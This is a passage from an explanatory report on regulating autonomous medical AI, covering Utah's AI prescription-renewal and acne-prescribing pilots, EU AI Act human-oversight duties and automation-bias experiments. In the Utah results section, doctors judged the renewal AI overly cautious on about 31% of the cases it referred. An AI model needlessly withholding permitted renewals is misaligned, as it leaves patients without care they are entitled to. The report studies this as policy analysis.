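*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker, Digital Diagnostics, also takes on contractual liability for the device's errors in place of the clinician, an arrangement the review calls "innovative but exceptional". This is reasonable, because a family doctor who cannot read the photographs has no way to notice a mistake in the result. It also helps sales, since doctors have less to fear from using the device. The company has promoted the principle more widely, and in *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations* it welcomed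 the American Medical Association's attention to who bears liability for autonomous AI.

The FDA did not make this promise a condition of authorisation. Its special controls for the device cover testing, training, labelling and software changes, but not liability. The value of a contractual promise depends on its wording and the company's ability to pay. This one probably does not protect a clinic that fails to refer a patient after a positive result.

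Whether autonomy is worth the risk depends partly on what patients would get without it. England has a national programme in which trained people grade photographs from about 2.2 million patients a year. Researchers there have tested AI as a first filter, with human graders checking every positive result and a sample of the negative ones. Retinal Physician reports that false alarm rates varied widely among eight commercial systems, from 4.3% to 61.4% of screenings where there was no retinopathy. The United States has no such programme, and many American patients would not be screened at all without an autonomous test.

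### Chest X-rays and skin lesions in Europe

Two European products apply similar conditions to other kinds of images. ChestLink, which reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, gained European certification in 2022.

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions for melanoma and other cancers. It can identify harmless lesions so that a hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist's review. DERM gained European certification for autonomous use in 2025. That year NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended it for three years while hospitals gather more evidence.

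With all three products, suspicious cases go to a specialist. The software decides alone only that a patient does not need one, at least for now. The most serious errors are therefore missed cases, which are also the hardest to discover because nobody routinely re-examines the patients the software has cleared. A hospital can reduce this problem by having specialists check a random sample of negative results.

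### No broader system yet

No medical device regulator appears to have authorised a general autonomous diagnostic system by December 2026, with or without a language model. The FDA's page for autonomous eye-screening devices lists three makers, Digital Diagnostics, Eyenuk and AEYE Health, whose products are still narrow. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AEYE Health's system on more than 1,200 patients. Like IDx-DR, the system screens for diabetic retinopathy in people without a previous diagnosis. As of September 2026, no regulated device on the US market used generative AI.

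A language model that diagnoses many conditions would be much harder to authorise on the terms that IDx-DR met. Its maker would need a reference standard for each condition and enough patients to measure how often the model missed it. The maker would also need a safe next step for every answer the model could give, including reassurance, because wrongly reassuring a patient with chest pain could be fatal within hours. Utah's trial gives AI a different kind of authority, to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written.

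## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began letting residents ask a chatbot to renew their prescriptions. The chatbot belongs to Doctronic, a company that also sells video appointments with doctors. In the first phase of the trial, a doctor must approve each renewal, but Doctronic plans for the AI to eventually send renewals straight to pharmacies.

The trial is part of a "regulatory sandbox", in which a state temporarily suspends some of its rules for one company. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. The office cannot suspend a rule without the agency that enforces it, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors.

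### The rules Utah suspended

In October 2025, the office, the Division and Doctronic signed a 12-month contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also relaxed the rules on remote care, so the AI does not have to keep medical records and make them available to patients. And it agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient.

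That last promise is hard to reconcile with what the state tells the public. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But in the contract, the Division gives up some of its power to enforce those standards. Patients can still sue, because the contract doesn't change their legal remedies. It also doesn't change federal law or any privacy law.

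Doctronic may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even after de-identification. But in its proposal, which forms part of the contract, the company promises to use clinical outcomes to train the AI. The contract does not specify whether improving a commercial product this way counts as a commercial purpose.

The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and vitamins. The AI may not renew controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics or drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The laboratory exclusion does not cover every drug for which test results are useful. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives kidney tests for patients taking it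 as an example of useful information for a renewal. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing the sedative butalbital.

### How the AI handles a request

A woman who has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, for example, proves her identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle. The software reads the label, checks that the name is hers, and searches Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, for anything more recent. If her dose has changed, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

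The AI then asks her how she takes the drug, what it is for, whether it works and whether she has side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, new illnesses, and whether she has had the blood tests she was due. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

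A doctor also takes over if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the patient may have a complication from the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or remotely.

The AI depends heavily on what the patient tells it. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that, unlike a pharmacist, it cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril. It also lacks routine access to the patient's medical record. A dispensing record will not show worsening kidney function, and may not show that a hospital doctor told the patient to stop the drug last week.

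The office accepts in its memo that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the trial covers. But it decided against requiring access to medical records, because an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and many of them would lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why.

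To support this choice, the office pointed out that pharmacists in most states can already give some emergency refills from dispensing history alone. In Utah they can supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. The office admitted the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know them.

It also proposed stricter checks for some drugs. Before renewing apixaban or two other drugs that prevent clots, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and send any case with a "yes" answer to a doctor. Patients would need current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. These additions are sensible because the right dose of apixaban can depend on kidney function, as in Xu's invented case. Without a kidney result, neither the AI nor the doctor reviewing its work could tell that the dose needed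 to change.

### Three phases of review

The contract reduces the doctors' role in stages:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The AI provides decision support in phase one and acts autonomously in phase two. Doctors will still review every case "soon after" the renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), but by then a patient may have collected the pills and taken some.

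Utah has since made the first step harder. Originally, 250 cases across all the drugs would have been enough, an average of fewer than two per drug, and most could have been for a few common drugs. Now each group of medications needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to phase two. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the contract, the total would be 2,250 prescriptions.

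Public sources confirm phase one of the trial but no later phase. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written seven months into the partnership, described the program as still in phase one. In late November 2026, the office's FAQ gave the trial's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and mentioned neither an extension nor a move to phase two.

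The trial may well be continuing, since the contract allows an extension of up to 12 months. The public should be able to check, because in its *Regulatory Relief Process* the office asks companies to publish the current phase every quarter, with the date of each change and the results that justified it.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results. A second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

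Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first doctor approved about 66 of these, a second doctor approved about four more, and neither approved the remaining two. Of the 28 requests the AI did not recommend renewing, doctors judged it overly cautious on about nine (31%). The harm from this caution seems modest, because those patients got a telehealth appointment, according to the state's data sheet as quoted by Human Progress.

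The 97% agreement rate is biased upward. As Fierce Healthcare describes the process, a second doctor reviewed the cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. In a fairer test, a second doctor would also review some of the renewals the first had approved, to see how many they would have stopped.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who may have been honest but work for a company that wants the AI to succeed. The state has started an independent evaluation, but its findings do not appear to be public yet. An outside team that deliberately tried to make the AI misbehave found possible weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch. The office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It had received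 no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst.

### What 250 safe renewals would prove

Suppose that 250 patients get renewals and none of them comes to serious harm. The true rate of harm could still be well above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to appear in a small group. If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the probability of seeing no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one at which a harmless run would happen only 5% of the time:

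(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If none of the 250 renewals in phase one caused serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 3/250, or 1.2%. The true rate could still be as high as 12 per 1,000 renewals, which would be terrible for routine blood pressure tablets. If phase two also passed without serious harm, the 1,250 cases together would lower the bound to 0.24%. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, Doctronic would need about 30,000 renewals without a serious harm.

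These bounds hold only if someone notices the harm. Doctronic must report bad outcomes that it becomes aware of, but if a patient has a stroke or a bleed two months later, neither the patient nor the hospital may connect it with the chatbot. The bounds also hold only if future patients resemble the first 250. That is a good reason to count each group of drugs separately, as Utah does, because 250 safe renewals of antihistamines provide almost no evidence about the safety of renewing anticoagulants.

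Phase one is also limited because doctors can block the AI's worst recommendations before anyone takes the drug. A clean record in this phase is therefore evidence about the AI and a doctor working together, but phase two removes the doctor's approval.

The agreement rates are more relevant to how the AI performs alone, but doctors can agree with an unsafe recommendation. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the doctor would probably miss the problem too. Automation bias could also raise agreement if the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

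Ordinary practice is not a very high standard. The office notes in its memo that covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests. An AI could closely match what these clinicians do, including their mistakes.

The results also apply only to the version of the AI that produced them. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that it knows where the AI was too cautious. This could help patients, but some of the caution may have been preventing errors. A retuned system should have to reach the same rate of agreement with doctors before it runs without supervision. The original contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate.

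Better evidence would come from following patients for several months and comparing their hospital visits, side effects and missed doses with those of similar people who renewed in the usual way.

### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of the trial only after it launched. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and interactions and ask whether the drug still works. Without that check, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

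The state refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was checking every renewal. It also complained that the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting. But it invited the board, whose role is advisory, to review the trial's data and future proposals, and the two later set up a joint working group.

Utah's reply is a good defence of phase one but not of the rest of the plan, because it relies on the doctor's approval, which phase two will remove. The board's case is also weakened because many human renewals do not get the careful reassessment that its letter describes. The board's complaint about consultation is harder to answer. Perrone reported in July that none of the five AI specialists on the panel overseeing the programme was a doctor.

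National doctors' groups sided with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

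The case for the trial is that patients are also at risk when they run out of medicine. The office's memo cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year and costs $100–300 billion. Some Utah residents wait weeks or months for a first appointment with a new doctor. Doctronic's founders argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*.

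An AI could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. Many other patients forget their pills, dislike the side effects or decide they don't need the drug, and faster renewals will not help them much. The office said in its status report that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. That order makes sense for safety, but it means nobody yet knows whether the trial's benefits justify its risks.

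The two sides agree more on liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. According to the office's FAQ, companies in the scheme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must carry insurance or set aside their own funds to cover it. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had criticised the original contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

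### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI write first prescriptions. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the company, Nolla Health, charges from $4.99 a month. Adults with mild or moderate acne upload photographs of their face and answer health questions. The AI chooses from a fixed set of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, and it must block or refer people who are pregnant or breastfeeding or have severe acne.

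ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 500 afterwards, and then check a weekly sample. The state's FAQ describes a stricter version, in which two independent doctors must approve each early prescription. The AI can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with it at least 95% of the time and it never misses a case it should have blocked. After a serious injury, doctors would again review every prescription in advance.

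A first prescription gives the AI more authority than a renewal, because no clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug. That doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. An unsuitable acne cream will usually cause irritation, while an unsuitable renewal of apixaban could cause a fatal bleed. How much supervision an AI needs should depend more on how severe and reversible the possible harm is than on whether the prescription is new.

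Utah has also approved Legion Health to renew psychiatric drugs, August AI to renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness to design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. The August AI and Expect Fitness trials had not begun by early October.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA has authorised it. The same question applies to Doctronic from phase two, when no professional would be approving the renewal, because the federal exemption for decision support covers software that advises a professional. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic trial, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

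### Should an AI hold a licence?

Utah is considering permanent rules to replace these temporary contracts. One idea in *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the medical board, is to license an AI somewhat like a doctor. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the Division would then supervise it the way it supervises human professionals. The slides also list alternatives, including formal clinical trials and keeping AI under a doctor's supervision.

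Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports a licensing framework. He argues that medicine standardised its training to protect patients from unproven practitioners, and that AI now needs common standards too. A licence would also be fairer than negotiating separately with each company, especially as Utah has about 40 new proposals to assess.

But a medical licence relies on a doctor's knowledge changing slowly and their mistakes harming only their own patients. A company can replace an AI model overnight, and a faulty model can make the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an approved tool without the scrutiny it first received. A licence for AI would therefore have to cover one version and a defined set of tasks, which would make it more like device approval than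 a medical licence. The company would also need enough money or insurance to pay for mistakes.

### States that reserve decisions for people

Other states have moved in the opposite direction. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may help review a request, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The decision must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, so an insurer cannot rely only on a model's predictions for similar patients.

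California restricts refusals much more than approvals. Doctronic's system is similar in that the AI may recommend a renewal but passes a possible refusal to a doctor. This approach suits insurance better than prescribing, because the patient takes a drug that a prescribing AI wrongly approves. When an insurer's software wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer usually loses money, and the patient's own doctor has already judged the treatment appropriate.

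Illinois passed a broader restriction in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may help with administrative work such as scheduling, and it may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

In 2025, Utah chose a lighter rule for mental health chatbots, which requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits how they can use personal information. The state has a practical reason to allow more automation, since the Utah Department of Commerce says shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care. Illinois gives patients more certainty that a trained person is responsible for their therapy, but it can't guarantee that they will find one. Some people who can't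 find a therapist will probably confide in a general-purpose chatbot not offered as therapy, where the law gives them little protection.

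## The European Union's human-oversight duty for medical AI

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can supervise it. Organisations that use such AI must appoint people able to do this. The EU does not forbid AI to make medical decisions, whereas Illinois forbids it to make them in therapy. Most medical AI counts as high-risk, but the supervision duties will not apply to most medical devices until August 2028, and a reform now before the European Parliament could remove them before then.

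### How a medical device becomes high-risk

A medical device must meet two conditions to be high-risk. First, the AI must be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under a law listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which includes the Medical Devices Regulation and a companion law on tests of samples such as blood. Second, that law must require an outside body, called a notified body, to assess the product before it goes on sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI devices meet both conditions, because software for imaging or decision support usually needs this assessment. Some devices in the lowest risk class are not high-risk because their makers may certify them without a notified body.

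The EU's high-risk classification does not depend on how much the AI decides. An antibiotic program that avoids FDA review by explaining its suggestions to doctors would probably still be high-risk in the EU.

A 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product, unless its failure would endanger someone. This could exempt a feature that speeds up a scanner's menus, but it makes little difference to software that is itself a medical device.

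### What the maker must provide

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the maker to supply the AI in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14* lists all five but gives no medical examples.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that looks for bleeding on head CT scans and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologists' list. A reasonable reading of the five requirements would be:

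| Overseers must be able to | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the program's limits and monitor it | Figures for the types of bleed it tends to miss, and an alert when it cannot read a scan | One overall accuracy figure in a brochure |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training with real bleeds that the program ranked low | A line in the manual telling staff to use their judgement |
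| Interpret its output | A mark on the suspicious area, and a clear statement that "low priority" does not mean normal | A red or green dot |
| Disregard or reverse its output | A button that moves any scan up the list | A way to correct the report but not the order of the list |
| Stop it safely | A switch that returns the list to order of arrival | A request to the maker's helpdesk |

The radiologists still read every scan, but the program's ranking determines how long each patient waits. A radiologist who finds a bleed six hours late has had the final say on the diagnosis but has not overseen the ranking. Overseeing it requires someone to look through the low-priority scans while there is still time to help.

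The maker may build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital to take, or both. It could therefore rely on telling the hospital to check the bottom of the list every hour. A built-in alert would be safer, because busy staff may forget to check.

Article 14 requires human oversight of medical AI to suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. It does not require a clinician to approve each output, though it has a rule of that kind for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even an autonomous system such as ChestLink could probably comply if people monitored its work and could stop it.

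The Act requires that people be able to oversee the AI "effectively", but it does not say how to measure this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. For the CT program, a checklist would confirm that the button for moving a scan exists. An experiment would put wrongly ranked scans on the list and count how many the staff corrected in time. The experiment would provide much better evidence, but a maker would prefer the checklist. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline*, but the EU-wide standards that should help settle such questions are late.

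### What the hospital must do

A maker can supply an override button but cannot ensure that someone on duty is allowed to press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore puts separate duties on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the AI, which is usually the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

For the CT program, a manager who watches a dashboard but cannot recognise a bleed would not be competent to oversee individual rankings. A radiographer who spots a large bleed on a scan at the bottom of the list needs authority to move that scan up without waiting for a consultant. "Support" presumably includes time, because a radiologist with 80 unread scans may formally be the overseer but has little chance of checking the order of the list.

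The hospital must also follow the maker's instructions. If the maker tested the program only on adults and limits its use to adults, the hospital may not use it to rank children's scans. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the program's purpose, for instance by submitting the right type of scan.

The hospital must monitor the program for as long as it uses it. If staff have reason to think that the program endangers patients even when used as instructed, for example because it misses bleeds on images from a new scanner, the hospital must suspend it and promptly tell the maker or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, such as a death following a wrong ranking, the hospital must immediately inform the maker first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months.

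Patients may never learn that the AI ranked their scans. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when high-risk AI helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, so a hospital that used the AI to sort emergency patients might have to tell them.

### Two proposals from one Commission

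Under the original Act, these duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards and other support were ready. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Medical devices would stay high-risk, and notified bodies could check them against the AI Act and device law in one process.

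On 16 December a different Commission department proposed a more drastic change in a bill to reform device law. The bill would move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. *Simplification for AI Medical Devices* (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026) explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to these devices. The Commission would instead write AI requirements into device law.

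This alarmed people who wanted to keep the oversight duties, because device law has no human-oversight requirement of its own, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*. The duties would lapse unless the Commission replaced them, and lawyers disagreed about whether it would have to. Kaufmann and colleagues read the bill as obliging the Commission to add AI requirements, while *Simplification or Back to Square One*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, describes only a power to do so and notes that no draft rules existed.

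The Petrie-Flom Center expected that clinicians would quickly notice the loss. Instructions written to comply with device law typically describe a product's purpose and performance but include little about automation bias, drift or the uncertainty of an algorithm's output. Clinicians would still have to use the AI safely, but its maker would no longer have a specific duty to help them oversee it.

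Industry wanted device law to be the only route to market. The trade association MedTech Europe argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that device law already has rigorous requirements for safety and performance, and that a second set adds complexity and may delay patients' access to new technology without raising the standard. This complaint is reasonable for work that both laws require, such as risk management, although the AI Act already lets makers combine much of it. The complaint is weak for human oversight, which device law does not require.

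Industry had a better argument for delay, because the standards that would help makers show compliance were not ready and many countries had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. Makers could have spent heavily on a design and then found that the final standards required a different one. The lack of standards justifies postponing the duties but not abolishing them.

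Critics replied that hospitals were already using the tools. In March 2026, *Medical AI at Risk*, by the health advocacy group Health Action International, argued that waiting for new rules under device law would leave patients without safeguards for an unknown time. It also pointed out that device law mainly regulates manufacturers and does not put comparable duties on hospitals. It cited the Standing Committee of European Doctors, which feared that doctors would lack the support they need to use AI safely.

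The point about hospitals is hard to rebut, because a notified body can examine the CT program before it goes on sale but cannot check whether anyone will be watching the list at night.

### The agreement of May 2026

On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament backed the move to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted medical devices to remain under both laws. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators expected a deal in late April but missed that date because they disagreed about Annex I.

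Negotiators reached agreement on 7 May, and the Council's position on medical devices prevailed. Machinery did move to Section B, which MedTech Europe attributes to sustained pressure from Germany. Parliament approved the deal in June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the Act's other high-risk rules had been due to start applying.

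The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps medical devices in Section A and postpones their high-risk duties to 2 August 2028. It drops the Commission's idea of waiting until standards are ready. Duties for the uses in Annex III start earlier, on 2 December 2027, so a medical device for emergency triage might have to comply by then.

The amendment also gives industry some relief from double regulation. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law gives equivalent or better protection, so that it can limit the matching requirements in the AI Act. This power covers Article 14, but the Commission could hardly use it there while device law has no oversight requirement. The power does not cover Article 26, so the hospital's duties would remain.

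Health Action International's side won on the principle but got little of the early protection it wanted. Its point that the tools are already in use is an argument against the extra year's delay as well as the move to Section B.

### The device-law reform

The May agreement left the December 2025 bill pending. Taylor Wessing's analysis of the deal called the question "settled" but expected the bill to become the main forum for resolving the overlap between the two laws. MedTech Europe said on the day of the agreement that it would continue its campaign over the bill.

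By September the TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, was warning in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform could remove medical devices from the AI Act. Some of its members are notified bodies, which have a commercial interest in more testing, but the warning was reasonable. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the bill on 3 December 2026. The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband responded the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

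The bill is not yet law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text, and the Council insisted only seven months ago on keeping medical devices under both laws.

If the Commission's original version passed before August 2028, Articles 14 and 26 might never apply directly to medical devices. Only a few of the Act's provisions, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and review, cover products in Section B.

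The treatment of machinery suggests how the rules for medical devices could change. The Commission must add the AI Act's main design requirements, including human oversight, to machinery law by August 2028, but it is not required to carry over Article 26. If legislators copied this approach for medical devices, makers would still have to provide an override button, but hospitals could lose their Article 26 duty to appoint a trained person with authority to use it.

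### What applies before August 2028

Until then, device law requires makers of AI devices to provide instructions and reduce the risk of errors in use. A notified body could therefore object to a CT program whose ranking nobody can correct, but it cannot yet enforce Article 14.

Hospitals have even fewer specific duties. They must comply with national rules on safe care, and with the GDPR when they handle patient data. But the AI Act does not yet require them to appoint a trained overseer or to suspend a dangerous system.

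Article 4 of the Act already applies to both makers and hospitals, but the 2026 amendment weakened it. It originally required them to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They must now "take measures to support" staff in learning about it, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A hospital that gave its radiologists a short course on the CT program's errors would probably comply, even if some of them learned little.

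Some products will be exempt from the new duties even after August 2028. If a maker lawfully sells one copy of a program before that date, it can keep selling that program without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares makers from redesigning products that already work, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and to put off major improvements afterwards. The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, which may cover some public hospitals.

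Hogan Lovells advises makers to design for human oversight now, since it expects the principle to survive in some form. A hospital that buys a scan-ranking program in 2027 need not wait for the law either, because its contract can require the override button, the off switch and the figures on missed bleeds.

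## Experiments on whether doctors catch AI errors

Most rules for clinical AI assume that the clinician will notice when the software is wrong. The US exemption for decision support relies on clinicians being able to review each recommendation, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on people being able to override the system. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving doctors wrong AI advice, and the doctors often followed it. But doctors who use AI usually do better overall than doctors who don't, because the AI prevents more mistakes than it causes.

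### Planted errors on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide whether a woman needs more tests. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

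| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

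The experiment is strong evidence that automation bias exists, but it doesn't reliably show how large the bias is in practice. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the 12 may have been hard cases that the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. A rating could also be wrong without changing the woman's care, since categories 1 and 2 both mean that nothing looks malignant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

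### Doctors with a chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, studied the opposite problem, doctors who fail to benefit from good advice. They gave 50 US doctors written cases to diagnose. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

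A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, had more encouraging results. In it, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about what to do for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher but took longer. Both trials used a model that is now several generations old.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

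Doctors with error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Both groups saw the same sound advice in three of the six cases, so if the whole difference came from the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

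The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group, or whether the doctors would have done better without AI, because both groups had it.

### The trials of 2026

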